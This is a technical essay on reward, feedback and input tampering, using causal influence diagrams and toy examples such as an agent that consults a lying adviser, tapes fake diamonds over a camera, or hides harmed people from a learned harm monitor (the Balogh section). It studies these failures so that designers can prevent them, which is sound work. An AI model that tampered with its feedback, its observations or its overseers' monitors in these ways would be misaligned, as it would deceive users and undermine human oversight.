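- The expert truthfully reports what the user wants, and the fool always says "rock". The agent gets no feedback while it is gathering.
- The reward is 1 if the agent has just gathered the object named in the latest feedback, and 0 otherwise.

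Suppose the user wants diamonds. The expert reports this, so D_1 = diamond. The first reward is 0 because the agent has not gathered anything yet.

If the agent tries for a diamond twice, it receives no further feedback, and "diamond" remains the latest. Its expected total is

0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

If it asks the fool, D_2 = rock replaces the expert's answer. It gathers nothing at step 2, but the rock it takes next matches the latest feedback:

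0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

The main plans compare as follows, where the intended reward is 1 for each diamond gathered:

| First action, second action | Latest feedback at the end | Expected observed reward | Expected intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond, diamond | diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fool, rock | rock | 1 | 0 |
| expert, diamond | diamond | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| fool, diamond | rock | 0 | 0.25 |
| rock, rock | diamond | 0 | 0 |

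A standard agent therefore asks the fool and takes a rock, which is worth nothing to the user.

Now let p be the probability that an attempt at a diamond succeeds. Two attempts are worth 2p, while the plan with the fool is still worth 1. Tampering is the better plan only when 2p is below 1, so at p = 0.6 the agent ignores the fool and tries to collect diamonds. The graph is the same for every p, since p appears only in the distribution of the next state.

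The length of the episode matters too. With n actions, trying for diamonds throughout is worth np, and asking the fool first and then taking rocks is worth n − 1. Tampering pays when

p < 1 − 1/n.

Visiting the fool takes one step however long the episode is, but the benefit recurs at every later step. At p = 0.8, the agent behaves well when it has two actions (1.6 against 1) but tampers when it has ten (8 against 9). A designer who tests the agent only in short episodes could miss the problem. So could a designer who tests it only with a user who wants rocks, because the expert then says so and visiting the fool only wastes a step.

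The formal test for an instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives*, does not detect this threshold. If the second action is fixed so that the agent goes after whatever the latest feedback names, and p is again 0.8, the best first action is to try for a diamond, with an expected total of 1.6. If D_2 alone took the value it would have had after a visit to the fool, the total would drop to 1. The test therefore gives a control incentive on D_2, even though the agent gains by leaving the feedback as it is. The 2019 definition of a tampering incentive avoids this false positive because it covers only incentives to change a variable, not incentives to preserve it.

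### Where to attach the reward

In the expert-and-fool example, the reward rule compares the gathered object directly with the feedback, so the reward's parents are the state and the feedback. An analyst could instead put the learned reward parameter between the feedback and the reward, or draw an arrow to the reward from what the user actually wants.

| The reward depends on | Formula | Paths from D_2 to a reward that avoid the agent's own actions |
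|---|---|---|
| the learned parameter | R(S_t; Θ^R_t) | D_2 → Θ^R_2 → R_2, D_2 → Θ^R_3 → R_3 |
| the feedback directly | R(S_t; RM(D_{1:t})) | D_2 → R_2, D_2 → R_3 |
| the latent intended parameter | R(S_t; Θ^R_*) | none |

The first two rows describe the same agent as long as the reward model is a fixed procedure, because the second formula only substitutes RM(D_{1:t}) for Θ^R_t. The shorter drawing is easier to read, but the longer one is necessary if the agent might alter the learned reward function directly rather than through the feedback, or if it plans by applying the function learned at one step to states at another.

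In the third row's agent design, the intended reward function is latent, meaning that it affects what the agent sees but the agent never observes it directly. Everitt and Hutter called this design uninfluenceable reward modeling in 2019 and direct learning in 2021. The feedback now has no arrow to any reward and serves only as evidence. Its only remaining path to a reward is D_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → R_3, which runs through the agent's action. By the information rule, the agent's only reason to influence D_2 is to learn more about what the user wants.

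In the example, this agent tries to get diamonds. The fool would say "rock" to any user, so his answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs. A rock earns nothing from a user who wants diamonds.

The agent also has a reason to ask the expert if it doesn't yet know what the user wants, but only when there is time to use the answer. Suppose the episode starts without the expert's advice. A rock is then worth 0.5 on average, because half of all users want rocks, while an attempt at a diamond is worth only 0.125. After asking, the agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 per step, but asking uses up a step. In an episode with n actions, asking is better when 0.625(n − 1) is greater than 0.5n, which means n must be more than five.

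The missing control path rules out steering the user's answer, but an agent that wants information may still obtain it in ways the user would hate. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

The diagram supports even this limited conclusion only if it has no arrows from the feedback to later states, from the feedback to rewards, or from the intended reward function to the states. These conditions adapt the assumptions about private, state-based and uninformative reward functions to feedback.

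Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning violates the first condition. In this framework, a person and an agent work on the same task, but only the person knows the reward function. The agent learns from the person's actions, which take the place of D_t in the diagram by Everitt and colleagues. Those actions also change the world, so a path runs from the agent's first action through the person's choice to a later state and its reward. The agent may therefore have a reason to influence what the person does as well as to learn from it, although it still judges the outcome by what the person wants.

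The analyst must also remove any information links from the reward nodes. If the agent could observe R(S_t; Θ^R_*), it could learn what the user wants without any feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent never observes the rewards and may not know how well it did even after the episode ends.

A programmer can easily build the wrong agent from this drawing. Everitt and Hutter warn against estimating Θ^R_* from the feedback so far and using that estimate to score every future plan. Such an agent assigns no value to asking the user anything, because it plans as if its estimate will never change. To match the drawing, the agent has to score each plan using the feedback it would have received by the end of that plan.

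### What the designer has to specify

To learn from feedback, the latent-reward agent needs to know how likely each response is for each thing the user might want. This is the distribution P(D_t | S_t, Θ^R_*), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

P(Θ^R_* | feedback, states) ∝ P(Θ^R_*) × P(D_1 | S_1, Θ^R_*) × P(D_2 | S_2, Θ^R_*) × …

Here ∝ means "proportional to". This form assumes, as the diagram does, that the states themselves carry no information about Θ^R_*.

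The agent can learn how its actions move diamonds, because it sees the positions before and after. It can also learn that the expert says "diamond" and the fool says "rock". But it cannot learn from experience which of them is right, because it never sees Θ^R_*. The expert says "diamond" if the user wants diamonds and the expert is truthful, but also if the user wants rocks and the expert always lies. Further conversations with the expert cannot separate these explanations, so the designer has to specify the likelihood.

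If the designer misjudges how reliable the advisers are, the agent can do the wrong thing even without an incentive to tamper. Suppose the designer assumes that both advisers are right nine times out of ten. After the expert says "diamond", the agent is 90 percent sure that the user wants diamonds, so it values a diamond attempt at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and a rock at 0.1. If it then happens to hear "rock" from the fool, the two answers cancel and its confidence falls to 50 percent. It now values the attempt at 0.125 and the rock at 0.5, so it takes the rock.

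This agent would not visit the fool in order to hear "rock", because under its mistaken likelihood it expects the answer to leave its confidence unchanged on average. The mistake makes the agent gullible but gives it no reason to push the evidence in one direction.

The opposite mistake makes the agent ignore good advice. If the designer's likelihood treats the expert as uninformative, the expert's answer leaves the agent's belief at 50 percent, and the agent collects rocks for a user who has clearly asked for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter see this as a drawback of direct learning. The agent can disregard good corrections as well as bad ones, depending on the likelihood it is given.

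When the feedback consists of the user's own actions, one proposal is to derive the likelihood by assuming that the user is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Everitt and Hutter object that this assumption doesn't cover feedback the agent has tampered with. A user who is pressured or deceived may act in ways that no longer reflect what they want.

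An agent that takes its reward from the learned parameter needs no such likelihood, because the reward model turns feedback into rewards whether or not the feedback is true. This design avoids the specification problem but keeps the control path through D_t. Everitt and Hutter's counterfactual design tries to avoid both problems by using the feedback the agent would have received under a fixed safe policy. Its diagram needs duplicate nodes for the hypothetical events.

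### When the agent can steer what it learns

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues approach the same problem by describing the whole learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and seen. They call the process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, and they compare riggability to Everitt and Hutter's feedback tampering incentive. They call the process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment that determine the reward function.

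Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1. The procedure is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father | Type of process |
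|---|---|---|---|
| both will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| each answer is equally likely, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

When the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. When the child already knows that they disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function. In the middle case, the choice of parent may change the answer but not the average answer.

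The learned-reward agent in the expert-and-fool example has a riggable process, because it can replace "diamond" with "rock" at any time. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with such a process may accept a plan that does worse under every reward function it is learning about. The example comes close to this. Asking the fool and taking a rock gathers one rock. Taking a rock and then trying for a diamond also gathers one rock, with a 25 percent chance of a diamond as well. The second plan is at least as good for either kind of user, but the agent prefers the first because it changes which reward function scores the outcome.

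Even an unriggable process can give an agent an incentive to do the wrong thing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of getting the function that rewards a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does better by swapping, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning. The path rule detects this problem because a path leads from the swap through the reward parameter to the reward.

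Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, for every unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward function and therefore the same best behavior. So a diagram in which no path leads from an action to the reward function can describe the chess agent that swaps its rewards and loses on purpose. This is possible because reward functions in their theory can depend on the whole history, including the choice to swap. A missing path to Θ^R_* therefore shows only that the agent cannot change that node. The analyst still has to argue that the node represents what the user wants.

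Armstrong translates between the two approaches in a blog post, *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. The *Pitfalls* paper has a single stream of observations, so to match Everitt and Hutter, he splits each observation into a state, which is an input to the reward function, and data, which is evidence about which function to use. The uninfluenceable versions of the two models then have nearly the same graph. Everitt and Hutter put the user's wishes in a separate node, Θ^R_*, whereas *Pitfalls* treats them as a feature of the environment and adds a rule that assigns reward functions to environments.

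Whether the user's wishes are part of the environment affects what can count as evidence about them. If they are, any observation may be evidence, including a display case the user has built for diamonds. In Everitt and Hutter's drawing, the display case is part of the state, and without an arrow from Θ^R_* to the states, the robot learns nothing about the user's wishes from it. Adding that arrow lets the robot use the evidence, but it violates one of the conditions for the claim that the agent wants feedback only to learn the user's intentions.

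### Why the 2021 version merges the two kinds of tampering

The main diagram of the 2021 version has no feedback nodes. Everitt and Hutter treat a reward function that the user keeps updating as the output of a learning process, and a single distribution for the next reward function covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. In the expert-and-fool example, the analyst can carry out the merger by removing D_t and keeping only its effect on the learned function:

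- if the agent is with the expert, Θ^R_t = Θ^R_*;
- if the agent is with the fool, Θ^R_t = rock;
- otherwise, Θ^R_t = Θ^R_{t−1}.

This has the same form as the update rule for the grid with tiles, apart from a one-step difference in timing. The expert corrects the weights, as the user did there, and the fool acts like a tile that sets the reward to "rock". The fool and the tile both change the reward function regardless of what the user wants, which is a good reason to treat them as the same kind of problem.

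With one category, the analyst no longer has to decide which kind of tampering a borderline case is. A robot that edits the stored ratings has arguably tampered with both the feedback and the reward program, and under the 2021 definition this is tampering either way if it violates the designer's conditions. The merged node also covers interference with the learning procedure. In the 2019 drawing, RM is a fixed formula without a node, so the agent cannot alter it unless the analyst adds more arrows.

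The drawback is that the merged diagram no longer shows where to put a safeguard. Restricting access to the computer stops a robot from rewriting the program, and checking who supplies the ratings protects against the fool, but both safeguards protect the same arrow in the merged diagram.

The merger also requires the current reward parameter to contain everything about past feedback that matters for the next update. This holds in the example, where only the latest answer counts. If the reward model took a majority vote instead, the reward function would be the same after one "diamond" answer as after five, but two "rock" answers would change it only in the first case. The analyst would then have to store the vote count in Θ^R_t or keep the feedback nodes.

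Everitt and Hutter bring the feedback nodes back later in the 2021 version, when they draw the direct-learning agent. Its rewards depend on Θ^R_*, so the diagram has no implemented reward function that could stand in for the feedback, and without D_t the agent would have nothing to learn from.

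## Drawing what the reward function sees

In the diagrams so far, the reward program has direct access to the diamonds' locations because R(S_t; Θ^R_t) takes the state itself as input. No real program has that access. The program in the warehouse receives a camera image, and the robot can tape a photograph of diamonds over the lens without touching the program or meeting the user.

To draw this, the analyst puts an observation node O_t between the state and the reward, and adds an observation parameter Θ^O_t that fixes how the state appears in it:

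O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t).

The arrow from S_t to R_t disappears, since the program now has only the image to go by.

| Node | Arrows into it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^O_1 | none | the clean lens at the start |
| Θ^O_2 | Θ^O_1, S_1, A_1 | the lens after the first action |
| O_2 | S_2, Θ^O_2 | the image at step 2 |
| R_2 | O_2, Θ^R_2 | the reward computed from the image |
| A_2 | dotted links from O_1, A_1 and O_2 | the next action |

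The reward is now R(O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t), and the agent may be able to change any of the three quantities S_t, Θ^O_t and Θ^R_t. It can move a diamond (A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2), alter the view (A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2) or alter the program (A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2). The path through Θ^O_2 represents input tampering.

Θ^O_1 is a parent of Θ^O_2 because a photograph stays on the lens until somebody removes it. The appendix to the 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper mentions this dependence in words but omits it from the formula, P(Θ^O_{t+1} | S_t, A_t). An analyst who copies the formula gets a model in which having a photograph on the lens at one step has no direct effect on whether it is there at the next.

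### Fake diamonds on the lens

The 2021 version has a grid for this problem, with one diamond and one rock:

| | | | goal area | goal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | diamond | goal area | goal area |
| | agent | | | rock |
| fake-diamond tile | fake-rock tile | | | |

The paper's text places the two special tiles at the top, but the figure has them in the bottom row. The goal area must include the second row, because Everitt and Hutter's solution is to take one step up and then push the diamond to the right.

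The agent and the reward program share a view of only the four tiles to the agent's upper right. The program gives one point for each diamond in its most recent observation of the goal area. Whenever the agent visits the fake-diamond tile, a fake diamond appears on one of the four visible tiles. Visiting the other special tile adds a fake rock in the same way. The fakes move with the agent, keeping their positions in the view. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake of either kind, all the fakes disappear.

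Θ^O_t therefore records what is taped over each of the four visible tiles: nothing, a diamond or a rock. That makes 3^4 = 81 possible values, of which the designer intends only the one with no fakes. If all four visible tiles lie in the goal area, the possible outcomes include these:

| What the agent has done | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| pushed the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
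| taped up four fake diamonds | 4 | 0 |
| tried to add a fifth fake | 0 | 0 |
| pushed the diamond in, then taped up four fakes | 4 | 1 |

In the last row the agent has tampered with its input even though the user has got everything they wanted.

Pushing the diamond in takes two moves, while collecting all four fakes takes eight. The first fake takes two moves if the agent goes round by the left-hand column to avoid the fake-rock tile, and each further fake takes two more because the agent has to step off the tile and back on. If the agent's own tile is the lower left corner of the visible square, the agent then needs five more moves to bring its whole view over the goal area. The last three of these earn 1, 2 and 4 points as the overlap grows.

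In an episode of n moves, with n at least 13, the honest plan earns n − 1 and the four fakes earn

1 + 2 + 4(n − 12) = 4n − 45.

Using the fakes scores higher from n = 15, where it earns 15 points instead of 14. As with the visit to the fool, a short test can miss the problem. If the program keeps giving reward based on its last view of the goal area while the agent is elsewhere, the agent can deliver the diamond first and lose no reward while it fetches the fakes.

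### Letting the reward depend on the whole history

An analyst can also give the reward node more parents. When a program sees only part of the world, it may do better by using everything that has happened so far:

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t; Θ^R_t).

Everitt and Hutter show that some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering whenever there is a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. The function can use the history to check whether the agent has followed that policy, and stop giving reward as soon as the agent departs from it. On the grid, such a function gives reward only if the agent goes up, then right, and then stops. An agent that heads for the fake-diamond tile gets no reward, however many diamonds it observes. The path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2 is still in the graph, but the agent has no incentive to use it under this reward function.

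Everitt and Hutter regard this more as an existence proof than a design, since a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. It also gives no general protection against tampering with the reward function, because the original function no longer determines the reward once another has replaced it. Their other remedy computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image.

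### Where the state ends

The fakes are part of Θ^O_t by definition in the grid, but in a real building the analyst has to decide whether they are, and this is the hardest choice in drawing the diagram.

Suppose the robot holds a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. The photograph is an object in the world, so an analyst might include it in the state. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so neither its relation to the full state nor Θ^O has changed. The robot's trick then follows the path A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2, as doing the task properly would.

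Everitt and Hutter therefore define input tampering by how the observation relates to the task-relevant features of the state. In the warehouse, these features are the positions of the diamonds and rocks. They go into S_t, and the photograph goes into Θ^O_t because it affects how they appear. In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter suggest changing a task-relevant feature at the previous step and seeing what happens to the reward function's input, a test they describe as somewhat loose.

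| Condition of the camera | Image if the diamond is in the corner | Image if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| clear view of the corner | diamond | no diamond |
| photograph over the lens | diamond | diamond |
| turned towards the wall | no diamond | no diamond |

With the photograph in place, moving the real diamond no longer changes the image. The same is true when a robot with a camera mounted on its head turns to look at the wall, and nobody wants to forbid that. The test can show that the relation between the diamond and the image has changed, but not whether the change is acceptable.

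The definition therefore also needs an intended range of variation. The agent tampers with its input if it causes the value of Θ^O_t to fall outside this range. Turning the head or switching on a lamp keeps the value within the range, but covering the lens does not. No graph contains this range, so the designer has to write it down.

The wording does not cover changes that the agent didn't cause. For example, the wind might blow a leaf onto the lens and push the view outside its intended range. If the leaf happens to look like a diamond, the agent now has a reason not to wipe it off. A rule that forbids only changing the view allows the agent to leave the leaf there, just as a rule against editing the weights allows an agent to avoid its user.

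*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, describes an older version of the problem in which the boundary is already drawn. It uses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box, a device that an agent may use to modify its own observations. The box is a function d: O → O that maps the observation the world would have produced to the one the agent receives. In the drawing in Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent supplies the program d as part of its action. In an influence diagram, d is the value of Θ^O at the next step, and the only intended value is the program that returns its input unchanged.

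Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent and argued that three of them would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent would use it to see the greatest possible reward, and a goal-seeking agent to see its goal reached as quickly as possible. A prediction-seeking agent would prefer the box because its output is easier to predict than the world. Exploring can make these agents almost certain that the box exists, and using it then has the higher expected value. The fourth kind, which seeks knowledge, would not use the box consistently. It has little to learn from a program it supplied itself if that program cannot produce truly random observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although they are written in a formal style.

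Everitt and Hutter treat input tampering as the same problem. Anyone can tell when an agent is using the box, because d then differs from the identity. This works only because the box sits at a fixed place between the world and the agent. If the agent instead holds up a photograph out in the world, the photograph reaches the box as a genuine observation, and d can remain the identity.

### Three borderline cases

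The name for a trick often depends on how the analyst divides the system. The 2021 version counts input tampering as a kind of gaming, so "gaming" in this table means gaming without tampering.

| Event | Gaming if | Input tampering if | Reward-function tampering if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's GPS receiver reports the destination when the car is somewhere else | the receiver has always misread this spot, and the car parks there | the car puts the receiver into a faulty mode | the car changes the destination stored in the reward program |
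| An agent's tape on a road sign makes an image classifier misread the sign | the image still shows clearly which sign it is, and the classifier is part of the reward function | the tape hides which sign it is, or the reward function receives only the classifier's label | the agent alters the classifier, and the classifier is part of the reward function |
| A robot hand hovers between the camera and an object, so that it appears to grip the object | S_t includes the position of the hand | S_t records only whether the hand grips the object | people rate the video, and their ratings train the reward function |

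In the GPS case, one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds the bug and stops driving. The car has tampered if it changed the receiver, but not if it only went to a place where the receiver was already wrong. The analyst may not be able to tell which happened from a log of only positions, readings and rewards, and so has to know how the bug works.

In the tape example, the diagnosis depends on where the observation ends and the reward function begins. A camera turns the scene into an image, a classifier turns the image into a label, and a rule turns the label into a reward. The analyst can draw the classifier as part of the reward function or as part of the observation, and each scene gets the same reward either way. If the classifier is part of the reward function, the input is the image. A few strips of tape that leave the sign readable to any person barely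 change the relation between sign and image, so the fault lies in the reward function. If the classifier is part of the observation, the input is the label, and the same strips break the relation between sign and input.

As Everitt and Hutter point out, a reward function takes a string of bits as input, and a designer can run it on any string. Nobody can do the same with the function from the world to the image, because its input is a state of the world. This difference suggests where to draw the boundary between the two functions. By this standard, a classifier that runs on image files belongs in the reward function.

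The cut also limits the available remedies. A designer can give an agent a copy of its current reward function to plan with, since that function is usually a program on a nearby computer. In principle, the designer could do the same with the current observation function. In the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter explain that they don't propose this because the relation between the state and the observation is usually too complex to supply and outside the designer's control.

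For the robot hand, the answer depends on how much the analyst counts as the task. If S_t includes the hand's position, the camera has always produced this image for a hand in that place, and the robot has found a state that the reward function misjudges. If S_t includes only whether the hand is gripping, the hand's position is part of how the grip appears, so the robot has changed Θ^O_t by moving the hand. When people judge the video, the misleading image also affects their feedback, which then affects the reward function at later steps. This is feedback tampering in the 2019 version and can be reward-function tampering in the 2021 version.

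### One view or two

The agent and the reward program receive the same observation on the grid, but in the warehouse the program has its own camera and the robot may have another. The full notation therefore has two observations, O^A_t for the agent and O^R_t for the reward function. Everitt and Hutter merge them into one node to keep the notation compact, but this affects how strong the incentive to tamper is.

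With a shared observation, the diagram has a path that Everitt and Hutter abbreviate as O_t → A_t → R_{t+1}. Written out for the second step, it is

O_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → O_3 → R_3.

An agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds also blocks its own view, so it may choose worse actions. On the small grid this hardly matters, because an agent that knows the layout can find its way without looking and has nothing left to do once it reaches the goal area. In a busy warehouse it could matter a great deal. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step with a clear view. With fakes over the lens, it gets 4 if it avoids the forklifts, which happens with probability q, and 0 if it is hit. Treating each step separately, the fakes increase its expected reward only if 4q is greater than 1, so q must exceed one quarter.

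If the program uses a separate camera on the ceiling, the robot can cover that camera and still see where it is going. The observation O^R_t then has no information link to the robot's next action, so the robot loses no information by spoiling it. In the example, q returns to its ordinary value, close to 1, and the robot has a strong incentive to cover the camera.

Even when the agent and the reward program share a view, the agent has a reason to keep that view informative, but not necessarily truthful. For example, the agent could fit a filter that makes every rock look like a diamond and every diamond look like a rock. The agent knows about the filter, so it can still tell which is which. The reward program cannot, so it rewards the agent for rocks. Because the agent has lost no information, the path through its own action gives it no reason to remove the filter.

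### Hiding harm from a learned safeguard

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tests two kinds of concealment in a small simulated world. People ask for water and are harmed if the agent doesn't serve them within two steps. The agent earns reward for a task of its own, while a separate measure rates each action by the harm it does to others and vetoes those it rates as too harmful. After training, the agent gets a new action called "hide", which earns as much reward as its highest-reward work, leaves anyone waiting unserved, and falsifies what a witness observes. In one variant, the report on hiding always reads "fine", although the person's condition is still observable. In the other, the waiting person vanishes from view.

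In the first variant, one agent used a measure learned from reports. The measure came to rate hiding the person as fully acceptable, and the agent did so at almost every step. Real harm occurred at a rate of 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while reported harm was zero. A second agent, whose measure was based on changes in the person's condition, stayed at the unavoidable level in both variants. Its rule counts a request that disappears without relief as a failure to help, so hiding the person did not help the agent pass the veto. Like a reward function that uses the history, this rule depends on more than the latest image.

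Balogh calls both variants input tampering. The term fits the vanishing person, because whether somebody is waiting is a task-relevant feature and hiding changes how that feature appears. It fits the false report less clearly, because the report is also the label the measure learns from. In the 2019 diagram, the report belongs in the feedback node D_t, which would make it feedback tampering.

Neither variant contains the whole path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, because the agent's own reward does not depend on the false observation. Hiding earns a high reward in any case, and the deception only keeps the veto from blocking it. The second agent's success also depends on evidence about the person's condition that it could not forge. Balogh acknowledges that an agent able to fake the relief itself would defeat this kind of measure. To draw that agent, the analyst would have to give the person's condition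 its own observation node and parameter.

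## Deciding whether to draw the human

In the diagrams so far, the user appears only through what they want, Θ^R_*, and what they say, D_t. A robot that can talk to its user may affect more than these two nodes show. Suppose it tells the user that rocks will soon be worth more than diamonds, and the user changes the reward program accordingly. An analyst can draw this conversation in four ways:

| What stands for the user | How the robot's talk reaches a reward | What the analyst concludes |
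|---|---|---|
| no node of their own | A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2 | the robot may gain by changing the reward function, by whatever means |
| fixed wishes that produce feedback | A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2, or no control path if the reward depends on the wishes themselves | the robot may gain from misleading feedback but cannot change what the user wants |
| a human state H_t that actions can change | A_1 → H_2 → D_2 → R_2 | the robot may gain by changing the user |
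| a human decision A^H_t with its own utility | A_1 ⇢ A^H_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2 | the robot may gain by giving the user a reason to act differently |

### Leaving the human out

If the diagram has no human node, the user is part of the rule that updates the reward parameter, as in the main diagram of the 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper. The same arrow then represents a robot drugging the user, truthfully pointing out a mistake, or rewriting the program. Only the designer's conditions distinguish these actions.

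Leaving a node out is safe only if the remaining arrows are still correct. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues give the rule that a directed path should lead from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. A diagram that omits the user can break this rule if the user has a memory. Suppose the robot flatters the user at step 1, which puts the user in a generous mood, and the user loosens the reward program one step later than usual, so that only Θ^R_3 changes. The parents of Θ^R_3 are Θ^R_2, Θ^R_*, S_2 and A_2. Θ^R_2 does not reflect the flattery, and neither does S_2 if it records only the positions of objects. The diagram then wrongly implies that the flattery had no effect. To correct this, the analyst has to include the user's mood in the state or give it its own node.

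### Fixed wishes behind the feedback

The second drawing has a node for the user's wishes, Θ^R_*, and feedback nodes that depend on it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an analyst who draws the feedback must also include the wishes. A user's answers on Monday and Tuesday resemble each other because the same wishes produce both. Without a common parent, the analyst would have to explain the resemblance with an arrow from Monday's feedback, D_1, to Tuesday's, D_2, which would wrongly imply that forging Monday's answer changes Tuesday's.

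If the reward depends directly on Θ^R_*, the feedback is only evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter express this in the 2019 version with an equation that holds for every policy π:

E[P(Θ^R_* = θ | S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) | π] = P(Θ^R_* = θ).

Here m is the last step. On average, the agent's final belief about the user's wishes equals its initial belief, so the agent cannot plan to become more confident that the user wants rocks.

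The equation relies on the wishes staying the same, but they change in one of Everitt and Hutter's examples of feedback tampering, where a social network gradually changes a user until they like whatever it shows them. The user's "likes" then accurately reflect what the user now enjoys. The analyst can call them corrupted only by comparing them with wishes the user no longer has, and a diagram with one permanent Θ^R_* can't show that the wishes changed.

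### The content recommender

The example of the click-seeking recommender in *Agent Incentives* does have a node for this kind of change. Its full diagram has these nodes:

| Node | Type | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| original opinions | chance | none |
| model of the original opinions | chance | original opinions |
| posts to show | decision | dotted link from the model |
| influenced opinions | chance | original opinions, posts |
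| clicks | utility | posts, influenced opinions |

Two paths lead from the posts to the clicks. The direct path represents showing people what they already like. The other goes through the influenced opinions, so by the path rule the algorithm may have an incentive to change opinions. The original opinions also affect the clicks, and the algorithm would gain from users who had started out easier to please. But no path leads from the posts to the original opinions, so the algorithm has no incentive to change them.

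The following numbers, for a reader with moderate opinions and two possible series of ten posts, show how the incentive arises:

| Series | Opinions afterwards | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from the original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm posts | moderate | 5 | 5 |
| angry posts | angry | 8 | 4 |

An algorithm rewarded for actual clicks shows the angry series. To test for a control incentive, the analyst keeps the angry posts but gives the reader the opinions they would have had after the calm series. With those moderate opinions, the reader clicks on 4 angry posts instead of 8, so the other 4 clicks come from the influence on the reader's opinions.

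In the redesigned system, the utility node is predicted clicks. Its parents are the posts and the model of the original opinions, and the influenced opinions node no longer has any outgoing arrows. The algorithm now prefers the calm series, by 5 to 4. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it continues to show posts people want to read.

A predictor trained on complete sessions would learn the effect of earlier posts and might predict 8 clicks for the angry series. To avoid this, *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post on its own.

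Removing the incentive does not guarantee that opinions stay the same. Suppose a moderate reader would click on 6 of the angry posts. The redesigned algorithm then shows the angry series because of its predicted clicks, and the reader becomes angry as a side effect. The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes such side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. By that definition, the redesigned algorithm still has an incentive for influence.

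### When the user can change

The third drawing applies the same idea to the people who supply the reward. It gives the human a state H_t that the agent's actions can affect and that can include beliefs, moods and preferences.

Everitt and Hutter used such a node in their 2018 report, in a model where a person provides the reward directly by pressing a thumbs-up button for 1 or a thumbs-down button for 0. The reward depends on the person's state and on O^H_t, what the person observes. The designer intends the agent to improve the state of the world, so that the person sees the improvement and presses thumbs-up. The graph also has three unwanted arrows from the agent's action:

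- to the person, as when an agent hands out a drug that makes people approve of anything, or implants false memories of its good deeds;
- to the person's observation, as when an agent plants news stories about how much it has improved the world;
- to the reward signal, as when a robot with the button on its head bangs it against a wall.

The report reaches mostly negative conclusions about this model. For a standard agent, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal, however the agent brought it about. A designer can give the agent a copy of a reward program to plan with, but not a copy of the person. The agent could try to infer what the person wants from the button presses, but if some presses may be corrupt, very different wishes can explain the same presses.

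When the 2018 report adds a learned reward function, it groups all damage to the person, their observations and their feedback as "data corruption", because the only problem such damage causes in that model is bad training data. An analyst who cares only about what the reward function learns therefore has good reason to leave out H_t. But a drugged user is worse off even if the reward model discards all their ratings, and a diagram without a node for the user cannot show that.

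Adding H_t has a larger effect when H_t includes the user's preferences. The permanent node Θ^R_* disappears, and H_t holds the preferences the user has at step t. R(S_t; H_t) is the value of a state according to those preferences. A direct-learning agent had no control incentive over the feedback when the preferences were fixed, but it now has the path A_1 → H_2 → R_2.

The expert-and-fool example illustrates the difference if the fool changes the user's wishes instead of misreporting them. Suppose the agent knows that its user wants diamonds, but can send the fool, who always talks the user into wanting rocks. Two attempts at a diamond are still worth 0.5. Sending the fool and then taking a rock is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The agent learns the user's wishes correctly throughout, and the user is pleased with the rock.

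The equation about beliefs also changes. For the wishes at the last step it becomes

E[P(H_m = h | S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) | π] = P(H_m = h | π).

The right-hand side now depends on the policy. The agent still cannot expect to fool itself about what the user will want, but it can choose a policy that changes what the user wants.

### Whose preferences count?

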